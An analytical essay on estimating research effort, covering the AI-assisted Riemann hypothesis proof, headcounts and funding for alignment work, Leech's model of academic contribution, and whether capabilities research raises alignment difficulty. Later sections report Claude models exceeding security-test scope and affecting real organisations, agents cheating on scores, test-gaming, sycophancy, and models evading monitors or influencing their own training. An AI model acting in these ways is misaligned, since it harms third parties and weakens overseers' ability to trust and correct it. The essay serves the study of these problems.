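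Removing unused code was not enough to achieve this. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers using automatic tools could cut only about 8%, so Sernau's team rewrote the proof. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the long version, and that the rest builds the theory it needs. The 6.6% is a poor measure of the share of direct effort because it mostly reflects how wordy the first draft was. That part alone is more than a million lines, or about 15 times the whole of the short version.

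Line counts are no better for comparing the work done on different problems. By length, proving the Riemann hypothesis for the first time was only about a third more work than Claude's 13-million-line check of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had already proved. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, describes a Lean project that checked the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. It needed 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines, and both figures are far higher than the line count of the proof for all heights.

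Checking time doesn't help measure effort either. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the long proof in under 28 minutes, while Rubinstein's run of six checkers on the short proof took five hours.

The count may not be complete. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but only if mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The effort ended in November if the target problem is to know whether the hypothesis is true, but it continues if the problem is to have a proof that people understand. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, which still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

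### Was the problem hard, or was it too early?

When a problem goes unsolved for a century and is then solved soon after a new tool arrives, people tend to conclude either that it was hard, because it needed an amount of work that only the tool could supply, or that it was never especially hard and people attempted it too early.

There is a good case for applying the first view to the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Many capable people had failed with much of the same number theory available, and Claude failed too in August. It is also hard to argue that AI happened to hit an easy target. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test.

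One argument for the second view is that if the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, attempts before about 1970 had little chance of finding it. Those failures show that the problem was hard with the mathematics of the time, but they are much weaker evidence about how much work remained once the later theory existed.

A human proof without AI would help to show how much the theory contributed and how much AI did. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing one for some time, and Ravi Vakil announced the 940-page draft a few hours after Alpöge's proof. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft has many problems and is far from ready. If Masullo can repair it, the theory was probably enough by itself, and AI mainly made the solution come sooner.

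The second view fits some smaller problems better. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, solved one with a ChatGPT subscription. Experts had tried and failed, but the AI found a method that no human had thought of. Their long failure was mostly evidence against the approaches they had tried. The same is probably true of many of the problems that OpenAI's model solved from a single prompt. The problems it failed to solve are more likely to be hard even with the tool, though a better model may change that.

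For planning, how much the tool will improve matters more than which view is right. In the example where the tool makes each researcher-year worth 20, spending 100 researcher-years now gives a 15.9% chance of a solution. If the tool is twice as good next year, spending the same 100 researcher-years then would give a 23.3% chance. Waiting is worthwhile only if the higher chance outweighs a year's delay and the tool will improve without help from the people who are waiting.

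## How large is the effort on AI alignment if related AI research is counted?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and any count of it depends on which systems the definition covers. A broad definition includes someone who trains a present-day chatbot to be honest, while a narrow one includes only people looking for methods that would still work for systems far more capable than humans.

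These two problems may need different solutions. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. A future system might design its own successor and submit several hundred thousand lines of code with an argument that the result is safe. If nobody can check the code or the argument, ratings no longer show whether the system is doing what people want. Methods for present systems could therefore succeed completely and still leave the narrow problem unsolved, although they might be a large part of the solution.

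### The 2026 dispute over who works on alignment

In 2026 two people who work on AI safety argued that almost nobody works on alignment. They defined alignment narrowly, as making sure superintelligent AI systems share human values or follow human instructions. In their view, most of the AI safety field does less direct work, such as testing what models can do, advising governments, or finding ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could cause.

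A longtime alignment researcher replied that a few hundred people probably work directly on the problem. This figure includes people who study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, how what systems learn in training carries over to new situations, and what happens inside neural networks (interpretability). The researcher expected much of this work to remain useful as systems improve, but agreed that the field pays too little attention to methods that could work at any level of capability.

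Other critics thought the line was drawn inconsistently. The original list included work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, but left out other work on present models that, like debate, might fail with sufficiently capable systems. The two writers later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and accepted that a lot of work is hard to classify. The two sides disagreed much less about what people in the field do than about whether work on present systems will help with far more capable ones.

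One way to avoid that question is to classify research by its main goal, which is how direct effort has been defined so far. But some interpretability researchers are mainly curious about how neural networks work, and nobody could tell from their papers whether to count them. Also, if someone trained a very powerful model mainly to study its alignment, the whole training run would count as alignment research.

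Another option is to judge research by its content. Research might count if it tries to prevent rare but serious failures instead of improving average performance, or if it explains a model's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. People can apply this rule without knowing a researcher's motives, but it favours the approaches that whoever writes it already considers promising.

### Counting people

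A September 2025 count found about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at 68 organisations that do technical AI safety research, compared with an estimate of 300 in 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year. About 490 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy, bringing the total to about 1,100.

The count included organisations that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it. In large companies, it included only teams working full time on technical safety, which gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The count missed many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. It also erred in both directions. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, while someone at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter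 of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

A 2026 estimate of 1,250 "safety researchers" adds 150 people at two British government programmes to the 1,100. The label is misleading because nearly 500 of them work on policy or advocacy.

A different counting rule gives very different figures for the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The tally reported from that column was 373 people, or 3.4% of the staff at four companies. It did not define a safety role, which could mean anything from alignment research to content moderation. Reports put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, while the 2025 count included only 25, ten of whom worked on governance. Growth within a few months may explain some of this eightfold gap, but most of it probably comes from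 the inclusion rule.

The narrow definition leaves far fewer people. Five research programmes try to address the causes of misalignment at their root, for instance by proving mathematically that a system's actions are harmless:

- Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, with about 50 researchers
- LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, with about 15
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with 8 to 12
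- the Alignment Research Center, with 6 to 10
- CORAL, a small American group of mathematicians, with 2 or 3

That makes 81 to 90 people. Even this may be too many, since Safeguarded AI dropped its planned prototype in November 2025 and now develops verification tools for companies. Without it, the total is 31 to 40. A new organisation, Resolution, has $160 million and plans to employ 40 to 80 people, but its research combines narrow and broad approaches.

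| Count | Who is included | People |
|---|---|---|
| Five programmes | Researchers on the root causes of misalignment | 81 to 90 |
| Reply in the 2026 dispute | Direct work, including some on present systems | a few hundred |
| Four AI companies, 2026 | Staff in safety roles, without a definition | 373 |
| Technical organisations, 2025 | Staff at organisations and teams focused on AI safety | 620 |
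| All organisations, 2025 | The same, plus policy, governance and advocacy | about 1,100 |
| All organisations, with more government staff | The same, plus 150 people at two British programmes | 1,250 |

These groups overlap, so nobody should add the rows together.

Comparisons with the rest of AI are even less certain. The leading AI companies employ more than 17,000 people, about 14 for each of the 1,250 people in the broadest safety count, but the 17,000 include sales staff and lawyers. Another common comparison, of one safety researcher to at least 300 AI researchers and engineers, relies on an old industry report that did not explain its method. Many of those engineers build ordinary products with existing AI methods, so they are doing neither alignment work nor research on more general capabilities.

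### Counting money and computing power

Philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, according to figures in the regularly updated *AI safety funder bulletin*. About $400 million of this was public grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The total covers policy and training as well as research, and counts some money twice because some funders give to each other.

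The same funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. This figure is less certain and includes more work unrelated to alignment. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling the amount it added to its published total in the first half of the year.

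Funding for AI alignment is growing much faster than the number of people working on it. Funders with figures for both years expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of technical staff had been growing by about a fifth each year. A forecast based on funding would show effort rising much faster than one based on headcount, although organisations need time to turn new grants into research.

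Totals of philanthropic funding leave out government spending. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian research projects that will each receive up to $165,000 a year through the AI Alignment Project, an international coalition of funders led by the UK AI Security Institute. Britain has also allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI.

Company spending is probably a larger omission. In September 2026, Anthropic began reporting how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed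 of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

The share of computing power is still a poor measure of relative effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computation than training a leading model, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team could therefore make up far more than 6% of the research staff while using only 6% of the computing power.

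The amount of money may still be large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that went to serving customers. If 50% went to research and development, and the July week was typical, computing for safety work cost about $300 million in those three months, more than half of what the philanthropic funders gave in all of 2025. If 25% went to research and development, the figure would be $150 million.

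Headcounts also leave out research done by AI systems. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If alignment research is changing in a similar way, headcounts will become a worse measure of the amount of work being done.

### Leech's model of academic research

Most of these counts include few university researchers outside dedicated safety groups. In 2020, the researcher Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics contribute to alignment without working on it explicitly. Leech thought the usual spending figures were too low because they ignored useful work by people with other aims. At the time, people often argued that AI safety was neglected because the world spent less than $50 million a year on it, and one narrower estimate was $9 million.

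The model starts with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. It then estimates the share of their work that is relevant to alignment:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety (the safety of present systems). CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, by which Leech meant controlling artificial general intelligence.

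Robustness is an example of the first overlap, since a system that fails when its input contains a little noise is both less useful and less safe. A household robot is another example. If its only goal is to remove dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a sofa, so developers need a better way to teach it what people want before it can be useful. SL is harder to judge because nobody knows how similar future systems will be to present ones.

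Finally, Leech assumed that academic work not explicitly focused on alignment is 80% less effective than work that is, so each relevant researcher-year has a relevance weight of 0.2.

To illustrate the model, suppose that 90% of AI work is on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, with the remaining 5% on neither. Suppose also that CS is 0.1 and SL is 0.3. These are not Leech's own estimates. The relevant share is

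(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3) + (0.05 × 0.3) = 0.042

With 90,000 academics, this is equivalent to 3,780 people working full time on relevant topics, or 756 after the discount. A review of AI safety research published in 2019 listed about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the dedicated safety community. In this example, academics would have contributed about seven times as much as those researchers.

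Nearly two thirds of the 756 comes from capabilities research, because it is much larger than short-term safety research. Changing the figure for safety research alone therefore has a limited effect. AI safety in a broad sense made up 3.3% of AI publications in 2023, and a preliminary and very uncertain estimate for 2025 is 7.5%. Increasing S from 3.3% to 7.5%, with everything else unchanged, raises the result from 664 to 891.

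SL matters much more because it multiplies both parts of the formula. Doubling it doubles the result, and setting it to zero removes the academic contribution.

| SL | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 378 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 1,260 | 252 |
| 0.3 | 3,780 | 756 |
| 0.6 | 7,560 | 1,512 |

Uncertainty about the number of academics has a comparatively small effect. With SL at 0.3, Leech's full range of 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives between 706 and 865 people. The academic contribution equals that of the 110 dedicated researchers when SL is about 0.044, which is why Leech thought the conclusion could hold even with very rough inputs.

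Leech intended the model as a lower bound. It leaves out companies, other academic disciplines, and professors' influence on students and policy. It also excludes the best-known university safety groups, because Leech had already counted them as dedicated researchers. But these omissions don't guarantee a lower bound if SL is close to zero. The model also counts only the ways other research helps, although some capabilities research may make alignment harder.

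The choice of subfield affects SL too. Leech noted that transparency, or making a system's goals and workings visible, was central to six of eleven prominent proposals for aligning advanced AI. That suggests a large overlap with academic research on explaining AI decisions. But a medical AI developer replied that over 90% of that research does little to explain how a model works, because much of it aims to increase users' trust. If so, matching research by topic would greatly overstate its relevance to alignment.

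A method that helps with present systems can lose much of its value as capabilities increase. In a recent test by Anthropic, the older model Claude Sonnet 4 detected 84% of misaligned activity by Claude Opus 4.6, and detection rates fell as the monitored models became newer.

### Does research help without the aim of alignment?

Several alignment researchers agreed with Leech that related academic work was large but doubted that it was very useful. One argued that the core problems need focused attention and that people pursuing other goals are unlikely to solve them. Leech agreed that it would be useful to identify parts of the problem where indirect work helps less, but was reluctant to add parameters to a model that already had many uncertain ones. Leech also denied that the model implied direct work was unnecessary.

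Formal verification shows why direct work could be essential. It uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise specification. But nobody has one for "does not manipulate people", so better verification methods can't yet prove that an AI system has this property. If alignment researchers write such a specification, decades of work on verification could become useful for alignment. Leech's model adds discounted academic work to direct work, so it can't represent this dependence. The multiplied version described earlier, which uses the square root of the product, would fit this case better.

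A related criticism was that Leech should have compared the value of results instead of the number of researchers. The same critic thought dedicated researchers had produced about 70% of the useful work. If the 110 dedicated researchers did 70%, everyone else contributed as much as 47 dedicated researchers would. If that contribution came from the 3,780 relevant academics in the illustration, their work should be discounted by nearly 99%, not 80%.

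Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better, but had used headcount because it was easier to find. He asked whether anyone knew of a review that could provide the weights. The critic also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions over two decades, but had described two pieces of dedicated work from a single year as more important. Leech replied that he had found the nine examples by chance, and that a systematic search would probably find many more. Nobody had done such a search, so there was little evidence for either estimate.

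Perhaps the most useful criticism concerned researchers who study a relevant topic without knowing about the risks from advanced AI. The critic thought their work might be only 10% less valuable because they weren't aiming to reduce those risks, but would not have been very surprised if it were 98% less valuable. In the illustration, this would mean anything from 3,402 people to 76. If the loss is large, persuading academics to take an interest in the alignment problem could make the same amount of research many times more useful.

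The estimate may also discount the same work twice. SL already removes short-term safety work that doesn't help with long-term safety. Someone who chooses a low SL because unfocused research rarely helps, and then applies the 80% discount for lack of focus, reduces the estimate twice for the same reason. Leech acknowledged that the overlap parameters were meant to capture part of the effect of trying to solve the problem, and might not capture it well.

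Another objection was that almost every cause gets indirect help. Many biologists study animals, but few people would conclude that animal welfare is therefore not neglected. Counting indirect help would not change the ranking of problems if it were proportional to direct work, but the proportion varies. Indirect help is likely to be largest relative to direct work for causes that get very little direct work, so counting it might make alignment look less neglected compared with climate change, but not compared with an equally small field.

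Leech replied that the absolute level of effort matters even when rankings don't change, because someone deciding whether to work on alignment would want to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to enter the field. Leech thought this was quite likely, since companies would need to solve many similar problems to sell their products, and expected industry to become more important than academia. But Leech did not think the model should stop people from prioritizing AI safety, and later judged that its argument was sound but its numbers were wrong.

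### From yearly headcounts to total effort

Total effort is the sum of these yearly figures. If the number of technical safety staff grew steadily by 21% a year and reached 620 in 2025, they did about 3,400 researcher-years of work from 2010 to 2025, nearly a fifth of it in 2025.

Suppose academics also contributed the same amount each year for the ten years to 2025, as calculated in the illustration. With SL at 0.3, they would add 7,560 discounted researcher-years, for a total of about 11,000. The total would be about 4,200 with SL at 0.03 and about 18,500 with SL at 0.6. The academic contribution probably grew, but even a large error in its growth would affect the total less than the uncertainty about SL.

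The narrow definition could reduce the direct part just as much. The five programmes on the causes of misalignment employ about an eighth as many people as the whole technical field. If that proportion had always held, their kind of work would account for only about 430 of the 3,400 researcher-years. The true figure is probably higher, because theoretical work made up more of the field in its early years. The remaining researcher-years would count as adjacent effort under the narrow definition, and anyone counting them would have to estimate how much of that work will help with far more capable systems.

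These totals affect how much one can learn from the lack of a solution. In 2023 one optimist about alignment argued that slow progress was almost no evidence that the problem was hard, because the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Including academics triples the total but adds little evidence that the problem is hard, because most of them were not looking for a way to align systems more capable than people.

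## Can research on AI capabilities make alignment harder as well as easier?

Research on AI capabilities can make alignment harder because it changes the systems that people have to align. A method that keeps a chatbot honest may not be enough for a system that works unsupervised for a week, which capabilities researchers are trying to build. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, stayed the same for three and a half centuries, so new mathematics could fail to help but couldn't make the theorem harder to prove. Adjacent effort had a relevance weight of zero or more in all the earlier examples, but here the weight could be negative.

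### A difficulty threshold that moves

Let c be the capability of the most advanced AI systems, D(c) the useful effort it takes to align systems of that capability, and Z the useful effort so far. The remaining work is

D(c) − Z

Capabilities research adds to the work done towards alignment when it produces something that helps with alignment. It also changes the total work alignment requires, because it makes AI systems more capable. It reduces the remaining work only if it adds more to the work done than to the total required.

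Suppose alignment requires 5,000 researcher-years of work (D) and 3,000 have been counted towards it so far (Z), leaving 2,000. Another 10,000 researcher-years of capabilities research then add 500 to Z. If the new systems take 300 more researcher-years to align than the old ones, the remaining work falls to 1,800, so each year of capabilities research has a net weight of 0.02. If they take 800 more, the remaining work rises to 2,300 and the net weight is −0.03. Leech's model would give 0.05 in both cases because it counts only the ways other research helps.

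D doesn't have to rise with c. Current language models interpret vague requests much more accurately than earlier systems did, which makes some mistakes easier to prevent. But if D does rise, a solved problem can become unsolved again. If Z is 3,000, people can align a system for which D is 2,500, but not a successor for which D is 5,000.

A rising threshold also lowers the chance of a solution. In the earlier example, 1,000 researcher-years had failed, the ceiling was 1,000,000, and doubling the effort gave a 10.0% chance of a solution. If D meanwhile grows by half, whatever its starting value, the chance falls to 4.2%, because 2,000 researcher-years now achieve only what 1,333 would have achieved before. If D also doubles, the chance is zero.

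### Studying real systems

One argument for a positive weight is that researchers can study a failure much more easily once a real system shows it. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

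However, greater capability also makes new failures possible, such as breaking into a network by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. That figure isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The incidents show how greater capability can add a failure to D and the evidence for studying it to Z at the same time, but they don't show which addition was larger.

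*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of possible misaligned strategies grows as models become more capable. Researchers then have more properties to test for, and each may be harder to detect. For example, a sufficiently advanced model might try to keep its goals by influencing its own training. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

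### Does the market pay for alignment?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that developers have a strong commercial reason to solve part of the alignment problem, because companies can't sell systems that ignore what their customers want. His example was a house-cleaning robot that throws away dusty valuables. On this view, some capabilities can't advance much until alignment does.

Leech saw a danger in the same example. Methods good enough for a household robot may be too weak for more advanced systems, yet they remove the obstacle holding those systems back. This is especially likely if alignment has several parts that are all necessary. Developers might get much better at specifying goals without getting better at making sure that a system adopts them, which could produce a more capable system with the wrong goals.

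There is some evidence that misbehaviour can slow development. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) to improve safety after a series of incidents. But people had noticed these failures. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against a failure that is very rare, or that appears only when a system predicts nobody will detect it.

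### Do safety and capability improve together?

If capabilities research made models safer in general, more capable models should do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using models that are now more than two years old. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

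| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
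| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the first three safety tests were at least as closely related to capability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

A high correlation could also mean that capabilities research helps alignment. A model can't reliably avoid doing what people consider wrong if it can't identify it. But in the tests, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations and also more prone to agree with the user. A single relevance weight for all of alignment would hide this difference between knowledge and behaviour.

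The correlations also don't show what caused the scores. Companies with the most capable models may do more safety training, which would make capability look more helpful than it is. The tests stay the same while the models change, so a rising score shows progress against a fixed set of failures. It can't show whether new failures have increased D.

More recent work shows that people can change safety scores without changing capability much. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. So even if sycophancy tends to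 get worse as models become more capable, direct work can reduce it.

In the sycophancy runs that compared the full system with versions missing a part, the full system closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Cotra adds that when a company reports good results on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the model safer or taught it to game the tests.

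### AI systems as alignment researchers

If capabilities research produces AI systems that can do alignment research, it may add far more to Z than it ever did through shared methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential.

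Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. After another five days and 800 total hours, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on new mathematical tasks and 0.47 on coding. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence that such methods fail on larger models.

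To compare their agents with more people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

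The comparison favours the agents, because they could test about 150 methods for each failure while the researchers could not test theirs. Even so, it suggests that an agent-hour was worth roughly as much as a researcher-hour. If all five agents in a team worked for those 6.4 hours, they spent 32 agent-hours on each failure, and the researchers spent up to 34 hours on each. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips they used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Counting effort in money instead of hours would therefore show far less alignment work.

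In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, and the two models were only two points apart on an index of general capability, a much smaller gap than the one between people and a system far more capable than they are.

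Both experiments used problems with a clear score. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason, and stressed that most alignment problems are less tidy. In a technical account of the same work, Anthropic concluded that designing good measures of success is replacing finding and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role in creating such measures, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at finding where another agent has cheated.

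Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about unintentional mistakes. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be those that people miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. Both cheating and unintentional mistakes would make the measured Z larger than the useful Z.

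In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong assessment made all the later ones unreliable, the chance of getting through ten generations without an error would be only 60%.

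The same AI systems also speed up capabilities research. If they triple the growth of both Z and D, the remaining work changes three times as fast, but in the same direction. The systems improve the outlook only if they help alignment more than capabilities. Chen and colleagues suspect that they may help capabilities more. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. Harder failures may appear only when a system has been working for days, whereas capabilities researchers usually get results sooner.

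### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even research that reduces the remaining work can do harm if it leaves too little time for the rest. Suppose 8,000 researcher-years of work remain, the field does 1,000 a year, and dangerous systems are ten years away. The field will finish two years before they arrive. A project that reduces the remaining work by 500 researcher-years saves half a year, but if it also brings dangerous systems a year closer, the margin shrinks to a year and a half.

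The problem is worse if some of the work can't go faster with more people. One alignment researcher gave the example of a problem that takes 1,000 researcher-years. Many people could do 900 of them at the same time, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years from start to finish. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer makes the problem impossible to solve in time, even if that research completes the other 900 researcher-years.

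A common reply is that many more talented people will work on alignment once dangerous systems are close. They would help with the 900 years but not with the four long tasks. Some conceptual advances seem to need time more than people. Einstein took eight years to get from the basic idea of general relativity in 1907 to its equations in 1915, and a larger team might not have been much faster.

The 25 years are an assumption, however, and AI may shorten such tasks. Levent Alpöge and Claude finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 41 days after the argument that started it. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI system could develop a theory of alignment just as quickly, but people might then need years to decide whether to trust it.

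The effect of one person's work also depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival company would have made the same discovery three months later, publishing it brings dangerous systems at most three months closer and gives alignment researchers the discovery only three months earlier. Publishing an idea that nobody else would have had for a decade could have much larger effects of both kinds. The weight given to capabilities research as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single project.

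### Safety that comes from limited capability

Danger may be low today because alignment is going well, or just because present systems can't do much damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in the first such report to "low" in this one. Anthropic argues in part that its earlier models did not turn out to have severe, pervasive misalignment, but it lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

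The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

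If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the low rating is weak evidence of how close Z is to D for more capable systems. The case for a negative weight would also be stronger, because capabilities research would be removing the main reason present systems are safe. That case is weaker if safeguards improve at the same time, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not think safeguards were the main reason for the low risk.

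### Which past work is evidence of difficulty?

The hardest version of the alignment problem concerns systems far more capable than people. No such systems exist, so nobody can test a solution on one. Even a large amount of past effort can therefore provide little evidence about how hard that version is. Davidson's late-start variant similarly excludes the decades when developers had too little computation for any attempt to succeed.

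It is still reasonable to count all past alignment work, because it gives a lower limit for D if D never falls as capability rises. In that case, effort that wasn't enough to align weaker systems isn't enough to align stronger ones, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that present systems are not fully aligned. But much of the past work was theory or dealt with one narrow failure, and nobody expected it to align a whole system, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about D. Success on weaker systems is even less informative, because it sets no upper limit on D for stronger ones.

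The choice of rule greatly affects a forecast. The previous estimate for technical AI safety was about 3,400 researcher-years up to 2025, and at the same growth rate the next year would add about 750. Suppose that only 300 of the 3,400 involved systems similar enough to those of concern, and that 400 of the next 750 will. The first two rows of the table use a ceiling of a thousand times the effort so far and treat D as fixed. The last two use a log-uniform prior with a ceiling of 1,000,000.

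| Past work that counts as failed attempts | Effort so far | Next year | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical safety work | 3,400 | 750 | 2.9% |
| Work on similar systems only | 300 | 400 | 12.3% |
| None, with a minimum difficulty of 100 | 0 | 400 | 15.1% |
| None, with a minimum difficulty of 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 0% |

The narrower count gives a higher chance because it leaves out evidence of failure, not because anyone has made more progress. If no past work counts as a failed attempt, the answer depends entirely on the assumed limits. If D is rising, every estimated chance above zero is too high.

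Old work can be useful even if its failure shows little. A method for interpreting small models may save years of work on larger ones, so it belongs in Z. Two totals, one for useful work and one for serious attempts at the problem, are therefore better than a single weight for both purposes.

It may eventually be possible to measure how quickly D rises. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using only what people know about the present one. Past generations could serve as tests. If people could predict most new failures and prevent them with existing methods, D would probably be rising slowly. If each generation brought failures that nobody had predicted and that took longer to correct than the last generation's, D would be rising quickly, and much of the work on earlier systems should get a lower weight.
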